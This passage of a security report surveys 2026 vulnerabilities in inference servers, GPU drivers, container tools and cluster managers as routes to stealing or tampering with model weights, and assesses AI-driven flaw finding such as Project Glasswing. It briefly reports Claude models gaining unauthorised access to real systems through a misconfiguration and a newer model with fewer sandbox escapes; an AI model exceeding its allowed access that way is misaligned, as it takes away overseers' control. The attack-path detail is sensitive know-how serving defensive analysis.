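NVIDIA's Triton has also had memory errors in its media code. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (May 2026) for Triton covers eight CVEs, some of them in the connection to DALI, a library that processes images and video for AI models (heise online, *AI Tools*). MITRE's *CVE-2026-24213* describes one of them as an out-of-bounds read, meaning the program reads past the end of the memory it should be using. The listed consequences range from disclosing information to running code. Triton r26.03 fixed all eight.

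Code execution is far more useful to someone stealing weights than a flaw that leaks small pieces of memory, because copying hundreds of gigabytes through such a leak would be slow.

Other flaws in media handling only stop the server from working. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports one from October, CVE-2026-116177, that lets an attacker without a login use up a server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, an NVIDIA model that accepts images. It affects vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, and version 0.25.0 fixed it. Such an attack costs a lab money and annoys its customers, but it doesn't help the attacker get the weights.

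### Missing and bypassed logins

The ShadowMQ servers did not check who was sending them messages. Other flaws let an attacker bypass an existing check. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) describes one in every version of Triton before r26.03, with a severity of 9.8. An attacker could exploit it over a network, without an account or any action by a user, and might be able to run code. CISA's entry in the record lists no known exploitation, but CISA wrote it on the day the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover later attacks.

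In July, MITRE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) described a second login bypass in Triton, which affected versions up to 26.04, including r26.03, the release that had fixed the first bypass. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) passed on a warning about further flaws in versions up to 26.06. An operator who updated promptly in May therefore had to update at least twice more by the autumn.

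The two Triton records also show how little an official description can reveal. Both list the same category of flaw, an alternative route around the login, and include code execution among the possible consequences. Yet NVIDIA scored the July flaw at 6.5 and rated its effect on the secrecy of data as limited. Each description is only two sentences long, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the July flaw was really milder, or why. A lab with its own security team can study the repaired code, and one that buys a lot of chips from NVIDIA can presumably ask the company.

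vLLM's login problem came from software that it relies on. Operators can set a secret key that every request must include. NVD lists a flaw in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 that let people use a model without the key. The cause was misplaced trust between vLLM's web framework, Starlette, and the web servers underneath it, so a reviewer who read only vLLM's own code could easily have missed it. The stated consequence is free use of the model, not code execution. That is still serious for an operator who relied on the key to keep strangers away from a private server.

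At large AI companies, a request normally passes through the company's own systems for accounts, billing and abuse before it reaches the inference server, so the server's key check is probably not the only safeguard. A login bypass in vLLM or Triton would then help only someone who had already got past those systems, such as an intruder on the internal network. Smaller companies that connect an inference server directly to the internet don't have this protection.

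### Models from outside repositories

vLLM can download a model from Hugging Face and start serving it with a single command. This is convenient, but it means that the server trusts whoever published the model. Before version 0.22.0, according to NVD, someone could publish a malicious model there that ran code on a vLLM server. The flaw was in a security check that Python skips when it runs in an optional optimised mode. Operators who used Python's normal mode still had the protection.

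NVD describes the attacker as unauthenticated, which makes the flaw sound easier to exploit than it is. The attacker needs no account on the server, but someone who runs the server has to choose the malicious model. For a frontier lab, the danger is again mostly on research machines that load outside models. The same applies to the restricted loader in TensorRT-LLM, since a loader needs restrictions only when the file may come from someone untrustworthy.

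### From a flawed server to stolen weights

An advisory on remote code execution shows that an attacker could run a program on a server that uses a certain version of the software and, often, certain settings. It does not show that anyone did so, that the server held weights worth stealing, or that a frontier lab ever ran that version. None of the official records for these flaws reports stolen weights or names a victim.

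The best public hint about which frontier labs use this software is the list of adopters on SGLang's GitHub page, which Lumelsky reproduces. It includes xAI, NVIDIA, and several cloud providers and universities. The list omits which versions these organisations run and what they use SGLang for, so it is unclear whether the flawed code ever ran near xAI's own weights.

In one recent confirmed case, an intruder took over an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that serves open models inside hardware-protected environments. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to take over the server, and from there reached other systems. They downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system. On 8 November they could also have watched users' requests as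 the server processed them, including requests in the confidential mode. NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project afterwards, which suggests that the maintainers had not known about it.

The confidential mode failed because the intruder was running code inside the protected environment, a possibility that NVIDIA's own threat model allows for. NEAR AI replaced its credentials, patched all its inference servers, and now scrutinizes the inference software as closely as the protected hardware environment.

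NEAR AI's report doesn't mention weights, and the intruder had little reason to want them, because anyone can download an open model. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether thieves can get a private model out of a data centre, but better evidence about whether they can reach the weights. A program that can watch requests inside an inference server can probably read the weights there too, so an intruder who got equally far into a frontier lab's server would mainly have to copy such a large amount of data without anyone noticing.

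## What flaws have been found in GPU drivers, containers and cluster managers?

An intruder who takes over an inference server is already running code on the machine that holds the weights. Other break-ins start elsewhere, in a researcher's test job or a stolen staff account, and the intruder has to get past the software that keeps programs, jobs and users apart.

A GPU driver controls which memory each program on the GPU can reach. A serious flaw in the driver can expose another program's data on the chip or, because the driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, give an attacker control of the whole machine. A container separates a job from its host, and a job that escapes can reach the host's files and other containers. The cluster manager separates jobs and users across machines. It can start programs on all of them and often holds the passwords those programs need, so a flaw in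 it can expose the entire cluster.

### Driver flaws in 2026

NVIDIA published fixes for five driver flaws on 28 January 2026. The UAE Cyber Security Council, a government body, warned that the January flaws could let someone with an account on the machine run code, gain greater rights, or read and change data. A larger batch followed on 19 May. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 flaws in it, which fall into these groups:

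| Kind of mistake | Flaws | Of these, could let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 6 | 4 |
| Timing and locking errors | 4 | 1 |
| Missing or wrong permissions | 2 | 1 |
| Poorly checked input | 2 | 0 |
| Unsafe default setting | 1 | 0 |

Five of the 15 flaws can only crash or stall the machine, which does little to help someone steal weights. One of the memory errors, CVE-2026-24196, lets a user of the machine read data that should be off limits, but not run code. Two other flaws are in the virtual GPU manager, which shares one card among several virtual machines. They matter most to cloud companies that rent out fractions of a GPU, since a large model usually fills whole GPUs.

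The most serious flaw in the batch is CVE-2026-24187, with a severity of 8.8. It is a use-after-free, in which the Linux driver keeps using memory after freeing it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* lists consequences from a crash to code execution, and gives the attack vector as "local". All 15 flaws have that label, meaning an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine.

The "local" label lowers a flaw's score. Version 3.1 of the scoring system estimates how easy a flaw is to exploit by multiplying several factors, one of which depends on where the attacker starts. That factor is 0.85 for an attack from anywhere on a network and 0.55 for a local one. CVE-2026-24190, a missing permission check in the May batch, scores 7.8 but would score 8.8 if an attacker could exploit it over a network.

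This discount makes less sense for a lab that a state wants to steal from than for a company mainly worried about criminals scanning the internet for easy victims, where it is reasonable because most such criminals will never get an account on the company's machines. An OC4 operation in RAND's scheme has a hundred specialists and a year, which may well be enough to get one ordinary account through a deceived employee, a supplier or a recruit. Once the attackers have that account, a local flaw is as useful to them as a remote one. Many of the lab's own researchers also have such an account from their first day, because their job is to run code on GPU machines.

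Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 of the May flaws "Low", but organisations that give many people access to their GPUs treated them as serious. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk Nvidia driver vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security group of a European research computing network, called for urgent action on any machine open to unprivileged users. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to a US network that pools computers for science, also rated the flaws high and called those in the Linux driver the most relevant to its members. A frontier lab's research cluster is probably more like these networks than like an office full of desktop computers.

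Operators don't always know whether a local flaw affects them. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a contractor asked whether a financial company had to install the May update, since its GPUs were on a network with no outside connection. That isolation keeps most attackers away, but anyone who gets in, or already works there, can still exploit a local flaw. Patching would have been slow, because the company had five driver versions on seven groups of servers and each update needed an offline transfer and a formal approval.

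Bad information can also delay repairs. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* told Linux users to look for version 590.48.01. According to NVIDIA, that version fixed the January flaws, and the May fixes for the newest Linux driver came in 595.71.05. A reader who followed the article could have believed their machine was safe when it had none of the May fixes.

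### Escapes from containers

A container normally can't use its host's GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes this possible by adding the GPU and the driver's files to the container as it starts. The toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host and may handle container images from untrusted sources, so a flaw in the toolkit can be very serious.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found several flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In September 2024 they disclosed CVE-2024-0132, which let a malicious container image reach the host's file system and from there take over the machine. NVIDIA rated its severity 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.16.2, but the fix was incomplete. Wiz found a way around it, tracked as CVE-2025-23359, which NVIDIA fixed in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, also rated 9.0, which let a malicious container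 gain full control of its host. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected about a third of cloud environments, and the July 2025 flaw 37%. Wiz sells cloud security, and its figures measure how common the toolkit is, not how many companies would have run a malicious image. The danger is greatest for cloud providers, whose customers bring their own images and may share machines with each other. A lab that builds its own images is at less risk, but it probably bases many of them on public ones, and an employee who can submit jobs may also be able to choose the image.

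Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so the kernel would remain a weak point even if the toolkit had no flaws. For sensitive work, NVIDIA describes an alternative that runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

### Ray and the missing login

Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python work over many machines. The company Anyscale maintains it, and OpenAI has said that it used Ray to train models including ChatGPT. People send jobs to a Ray cluster through a web interface that did not require authentication by default, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster.

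Security researchers reported this in 2023, and it became CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability. The company argued that Ray is meant to run whatever code users submit, and it instructs operators in its documentation to keep clusters inside a controlled network. On this view, exposing Ray to the open internet is a configuration mistake by the operator, and Ray has no coding error to fix.

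Attackers exploited the exposed clusters anyway. In March 2024 Oligo, which later found the ShadowMQ flaws, described a campaign it called ShadowRay that had been running since at least September 2023. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The intruders used many of them to mine cryptocurrency, and from some they also obtained database passwords, cloud credentials, and keys for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Oligo said many security scanners did not report the problem because the CVE was disputed.

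A second campaign, which Oligo described in November 2025, spread by using compromised clusters to attack others. Some of the intruders stole data as well as computing time. Oligo thought the attackers had written some of their code with AI. It also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet.

Ray's lack of a login by default was a security problem because so many operators exposed this private tool to the whole internet, although Anyscale was right that no patch can make up for that mistake. By late 2023, the company had partly accepted that the default was a problem. It promised to add a login as an extra layer of defence, but maintained that users should not rely on it. Ray 2.52 added the login in late 2025 as an option that operators had to turn on.

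The dispute also points to a limit of AI auditing. An AI system auditing Ray's source code may correctly conclude that the program works as documented. To find the danger, it would have to examine a particular cluster's network settings, and only the lab that runs the cluster, or someone the lab trusts, can give it that access.

### Kubernetes and Slurm

Clusters that don't use Ray can fail in similar ways. In July 2024 Wiz reported flaws in SAP AI Core, a cloud service on which companies train and run their own models. Wiz's researchers started with the ordinary rights of a customer running a training job and gained administrator's rights over the service's Kubernetes cluster. They could reach other customers' cloud credentials and private AI files, including models. Several internal services required no login. SAP fixed the problems, and Wiz reported no theft. SAP is not a frontier lab,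 but the case is closer to weight theft than most published flaws because the researchers could reach other companies' private models.

Some Kubernetes flaws affect GPU clusters because those clusters use the same add-ons as other clusters. In March 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-1974, a flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in a popular component that directs outside traffic into a cluster. Anyone on the cluster's internal network could use it to run code and read the passwords and keys the component had access to, which by default included all those stored in the cluster. The maintainers fixed it in versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1.

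Slurm is the usual job manager on scientific supercomputers, and many AI training clusters run it too. CVE-2025-43904 let a coordinator, who normally manages a single group's accounts, promote a user to administrator of the whole system. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, fixed the flaw in May 2025. Only an insider, or someone with an insider's account, could exploit it, so a small organisation might reasonably have waited for its next routine update. A lab trying to reach RAND's SL3, which includes protection against insiders, would have had more reason to patch quickly.

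### Leaks and faults in GPU memory

Some weaknesses are in the memory chips or the way a GPU handles them, below the level of any driver setting. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), which affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there and reconstruct a language model's answers. The researchers did not find the problem on NVIDIA's GPUs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which shared GPU hardware leaked pixels and model parameters to a neighbouring program.

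Their own paper is about Rowhammer, which is mainly a way to tamper with data. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in closely packed rows. A program that accesses some rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even if it has no permission to read or write those rows.

In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. The university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the team flipped a single bit in the exponent of one model weight. A computer stores a weight much like a number in scientific notation, and in one common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent changes the value by a factor of 65,536. The accuracy of the image-recognition models they tested fell from as much as 80% to under 1%. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues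 Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* warned that a malicious customer on a shared cloud platform could silently damage another customer's model this way.

Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, became a threat to secrecy in 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reported that two teams had independently used bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the host computer's memory. An intruder with that control can read anything on the machine, including weights. Both attacks worked only when the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off, as it is by default on many machines. Lin and colleagues reported a third attack that worked with the IOMMU on.

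NVIDIA's main advice had been to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three may go unnoticed. The 2025 attack produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, so two or three in the same block were very unlikely. Lin and colleagues produced about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same type of card with error correction off. With it on, they still flipped more than one bit in the same block often enough to take control of the host.

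The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported such takeovers on four kinds of card, but the paper demonstrates one with error correction turned on for only the A6000. The other three cards were rented, and the cloud provider didn't let the researchers turn error correction on. The researchers also found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the type of memory in NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs. They argue that error correction on newer server GPUs has similar limits, which would matter if someone learned to flip bits there. For now, the result is a stronger warning about research workstations and cheaper cloud GPUs than about the chips that serve frontier models.

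Lin and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies in April 2026, four months before publication. The delay protected operators less than it would have with a software flaw, because no update can replace the memory chips. OSG (2026) told its members that a new driver would not fully solve the problem and asked them to check that error correction and the IOMMU were turned on.

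In another project, published in October 2026, researchers at the security company Eclypsium tampered with models' weights after the models had loaded. Lyngaas (2026) first reported the work for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. According to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the researchers altered one model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. Another altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attacks took less than a minute, and users had no sign that anything had changed.

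Cryptographic signatures would not have prevented this, because the attacker changes the copy in memory after the loader has checked the file on disk (International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). The change can also be subtler than a wrong medical answer. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a model could be biased towards writing insecure code. For a lab whose models write much of its own software, this bias could be worse than an obvious failure.

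Eclypsium's attacker must already have powerful access to the machine, and according to Geller, the easiest place to get it is the host computer, with its kernel and graphics drivers. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of how much damage a break-in can do than of how likely one is. Eclypsium sells tools for checking hardware and firmware, but two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed its findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block them. That is plausible as long as the controls work, but the driver is one of them, and NVIDIA had fixed at least 20 driver flaws earlier that year.

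## How well do AI systems find flaws in this software?

Many flaws in model loaders, inference servers and drivers are coding mistakes that a patient reader could spot. In AI auditing, a language model reads a program's source code and points out possible flaws, and then people or other tools check whether each one is real.

Two older kinds of tool can find some of these flaws. A static analyser searches code for known dangerous patterns, such as a call that loads a pickle, but it raises many false alarms, as older scanners of model files do. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes, so it misses flaws that don't cause one. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a commercial auditing tool that instead traces how data moves through a program and how its parts interact across files. For each finding, the tool reports its confidence,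 the likely severity and a way to reproduce the problem, and suggests a fix.

For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The library would have accepted a forged certificate without crashing, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would have missed the problem. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, now has a patch.

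Memory errors are the easiest findings to check, because an input that crashes the program is good evidence that the error is real. To confirm a missing permission check, someone has to decide what the program was meant to allow. In November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard of its findings in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026) listed 95 CVEs by number, about two-thirds of them memory errors. The rest included several login bypasses.

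### Project Glasswing in May 2026

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the partners included NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

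Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in its first results, on 22 May, that partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic withheld the details of most partner findings to protect users, so outsiders can't check the total of ten thousand.

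Anthropic reported that it ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and got 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. More than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had estimated. If the rest of the 6,202 were confirmed at the same rate, the search would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

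Far fewer flaws had been repaired than found. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, the people who look after each project. Maintainers had patched 75 of them and published advisories for 65. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed for a fix, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and others were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include patched flaws, so the typical wait was probably longer.

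Companies that audited their own code patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies had paid staff and could change their code as soon as they understood a problem, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers who have to respond to reports from strangers.

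Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost none had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. Anthropic has since addressed part of this objection on the dashboard, where it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered them. The hashes cover only the open-source findings, not those in partners' private software.

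### The count in November 2026

A post on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's May totals, which cover flaws of every severity. These totals are a better comparison for the November totals than the 75 patches for 530 serious flaws.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
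| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in five months, but the number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In mid-November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still not public after the 90-day deadline. The company gave the maintainers in those cases another 30 days.

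Human review is also falling behind. By November the outside firms had examined 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August figure as 5,008, so the firms reviewed fewer than 1,400 more in about ten weeks, while the list of candidates grew by nearly 12,000 over roughly the same period. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

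The firms confirmed 6,009 of the candidates they examined, or 94.2%. This rate can't be applied to the whole list, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures how often Claude is right that a bug exists and overstates how many new and useful discoveries it makes.

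Claude is less reliable at picking out the worst flaws. On the dashboard, its severity ratings matched those of the outside firms for 88% of 1,868 findings. But of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170 and rated most of the others high. The comparison may also overstate Claude's accuracy, because it covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or meant to report, which probably excludes weak ones.

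*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is much more critical. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published that year, and found evidence of exploitation for only two of them. A low count is expected, because attackers exploit only a small share of all catalogued flaws, and it is weak evidence of how severe the others are.

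VulnCheck also wrote that only 217 of Anthropic's findings had been fixed, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure. It comes from the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings, while the dashboard's summary for the same day shows 629 patches. The reason for the gap is unclear, but 217 is probably too low, because projects usually publish a CVE together with a fix and VulnCheck itself had found 442 CVEs.

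The ledger also marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, meaning bugs that Anthropic had already listed under another entry. These are mostly evidence that Claude finds the same bug repeatedly and that Anthropic was slow to notice. VulnCheck took them as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, but Anthropic counts a finding that repeats an outsider's report as withdrawn. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn findings, some of which were withdrawn for other reasons.

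VulnCheck's strongest evidence concerns curl, a program for transferring data whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. Curl's maintainers published 34 reports from it. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. They therefore confirmed about a quarter of the reports they had assessed, compared with the 94.2% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed elsewhere. Curl is an unusually hard test because so few mistakes are left in it. A maintainer may also accept that a bug is real but deny that it endangers anyone. A lab that audits its own software will probably see a higher rate of false alarms as the code gets cleaner.

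### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The Glasswing totals reflect both how good the model is and how much computing Anthropic and its partners used. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, tried to separate these two factors. It distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw in an attack.

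Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploitation, into a single index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI had no good test of how well models find flaws, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on the available ones. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, on which language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But according to Epoch AI, the model in CyberGym is given a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. This is closer to confirming a flaw than to discovering one in unfamiliar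 code.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview's release. A better model could explain this, but so could the $100 million in credits, since older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

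Curl provided a more direct comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. Either those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could, or curl had few flaws left to find.

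Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages as an auditor were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both depend partly on its skill at exploitation, because a model can confirm that a flaw is real by demonstrating an attack. These advantages may help defenders more than a longer list of possible flaws would, because few people are available to check each one.

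Building an exploit for one program is still much easier than breaking into a well-run company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks, though it completed the harder one in only three of ten attempts. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

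These results are from the first half of 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5, released in June, modestly better than Mythos Preview. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic had measured a further improvement in finding flaws.

### How many flaws in ML software can be traced to AI?

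None of the flaws Anthropic had published by early November was in a training framework or an inference server. The closest were in software that isolates programs on a shared machine. A flaw in runc, which starts most containers, let a malicious container image write to the host's files (CVE-2026-41579, rated medium). Another was a memory error in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines (CVE-2026-5747, high). Two more were in the Linux kernel and let an ordinary user gain extra privileges (CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074, both high). Most of the 680 projects that received reports are still anonymous, so Claude may also have found unpublished flaws in software such as PyTorch or vLLM.

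The best public evidence about ML software comes from a smaller programme. TrendAI's *Introducing ÆSIR* describes a system that the security company Trend Micro has used to audit AI infrastructure since mid-2025. One part, MIMIR, tracks reports of known flaws and attacks. Another, FENRIR, reads source code and looks for similar mistakes. Human researchers choose which software to examine, confirm each flaw, judge its effect and report it to the developer. TrendAI says FENRIR can search a large body of code in hours, while a person might need weeks.

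TrendAI credits ÆSIR with 21 critical CVEs, but its list repeats two CVE numbers, leaving 19. At least one of the entries scored 7.3, which is below critical. Ten of the 19 CVEs are in Tencent's AI projects, six in NVIDIA software, one in MLflow (a program for tracking machine learning experiments) and two in tools that connect AI assistants to other programs. TrendAI counted more than 1,000 AI-related CVEs for 2025 alone, so ÆSIR has contributed only a small fraction.

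Thirteen of the 19 flaws involve unsafe deserialization, the same mistake that made pickle files and the ShadowMQ servers dangerous. ÆSIR is good evidence that AI can find more instances of a well-known mistake across many projects, but weaker evidence that it can find new kinds. Few of the affected programs are likely to handle a frontier lab's best model. The most relevant is NVIDIA's Megatron training library, which had a remote code execution flaw (CVE-2025-23357).

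ÆSIR also helped check patches. In May 2025 FENRIR flagged two flaws in NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T, software for robots. One allowed remote code execution and the other let an attacker bypass a login. NVIDIA patched both in August. TrendAI's researchers then studied the patches, suspected they were incomplete and had FENRIR examine the new code. They found a way around each patch, and NVIDIA issued further patches in November. TrendAI writes that this second round needed human experts to direct the AI, although much stronger models have come out since.

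NVIDIA's records show none of this. On its acknowledgements page, NVIDIA credits all six ÆSIR flaws to a human researcher, in one case together with a second person, and doesn't mention AI. The newest part of the page lists about 150 CVE numbers, and NVIDIA credits an automated tool for only one of them, CVE-2025-33250. The tool, Atuin, is a discovery engine from the Chinese company Tencent and shares the credit with a team of people. NVIDIA has also thanked an AI agent made by Wiz, but without linking it to a CVE.

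Together, ÆSIR and Atuin account for 20 CVEs in AI software that the public can trace to an automated tool. The true number is at least that and could be many times higher, because nearly all of the other 150 or so recent NVIDIA entries credit only a person's name, a nickname or a team. Some of those people surely used AI, but the names don't show which ones. A long run of CVEs credited to one finder isn't a reliable sign of AI use either, since NVIDIA's own security team had a run of 20 in 2022, before language models could do this work. Advisories for frameworks and inference servers have the same problem, as do those of any project that credits people without naming their tools.

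Even an AI developer that tracks the flaws its models find may undercount them. In June, VulnCheck found that Anthropic's ledger linked only 14 of the flaws it had published to a CVE, although all of them had one. It also found that maintainers had released patches for some flaws before Anthropic reported them. Credit for such a flaw depends on who reported it first, so there may be no public record that the AI found it too.

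### What an AI audit may miss

Source code doesn't contain every weakness, as the exposed Ray clusters showed. AI can find an unsafe default when it appears in the code. Two of ÆSIR's CVEs, for example, concern weak password rules in MLflow and a missing login check in AIStore, NVIDIA's storage system for AI data. But operators can also misconfigure sound software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment.

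Some tests of AI models also cover misconfigurations. OpenAI has 15 simulated networks in which a model has to exploit them along with software flaws, according to Epoch AI's review. The results combine the two, so they don't show how many of a real cluster's misconfigurations a model would notice. Wiz's agent also tests running applications. That might explain why NVIDIA thanked it without listing a CVE, since problems in a company's own online services rarely get one.

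AI may find unsafe designs easily, but the developers may not fix them if they think the program works as intended, as Anyscale said of Ray. Some weaknesses, such as Rowhammer, are in hardware rather than software.

The evidence so far suggests that AI can readily find flaws in private code, which is difficult for outsiders to audit. Several Glasswing partners ran Mythos Preview on code that only they could read. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs were in its own most important systems, and its team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks, frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Amazon Web Services reported that Mythos Preview found further improvements to make in some of its best-tested code. These accounts come from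 customers with early access to the product and include few details, but they suggest that a lab can audit its private training and serving code about as well as open-source software, as long as it has enough engineers to check the findings and fix the real flaws.

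## Does finding a flaw help defenders more than attackers?

AI auditing protects model weights only if it removes flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. That depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and on whether the repairs reach the machines in time. Security researchers debated both questions long before language models could read code.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

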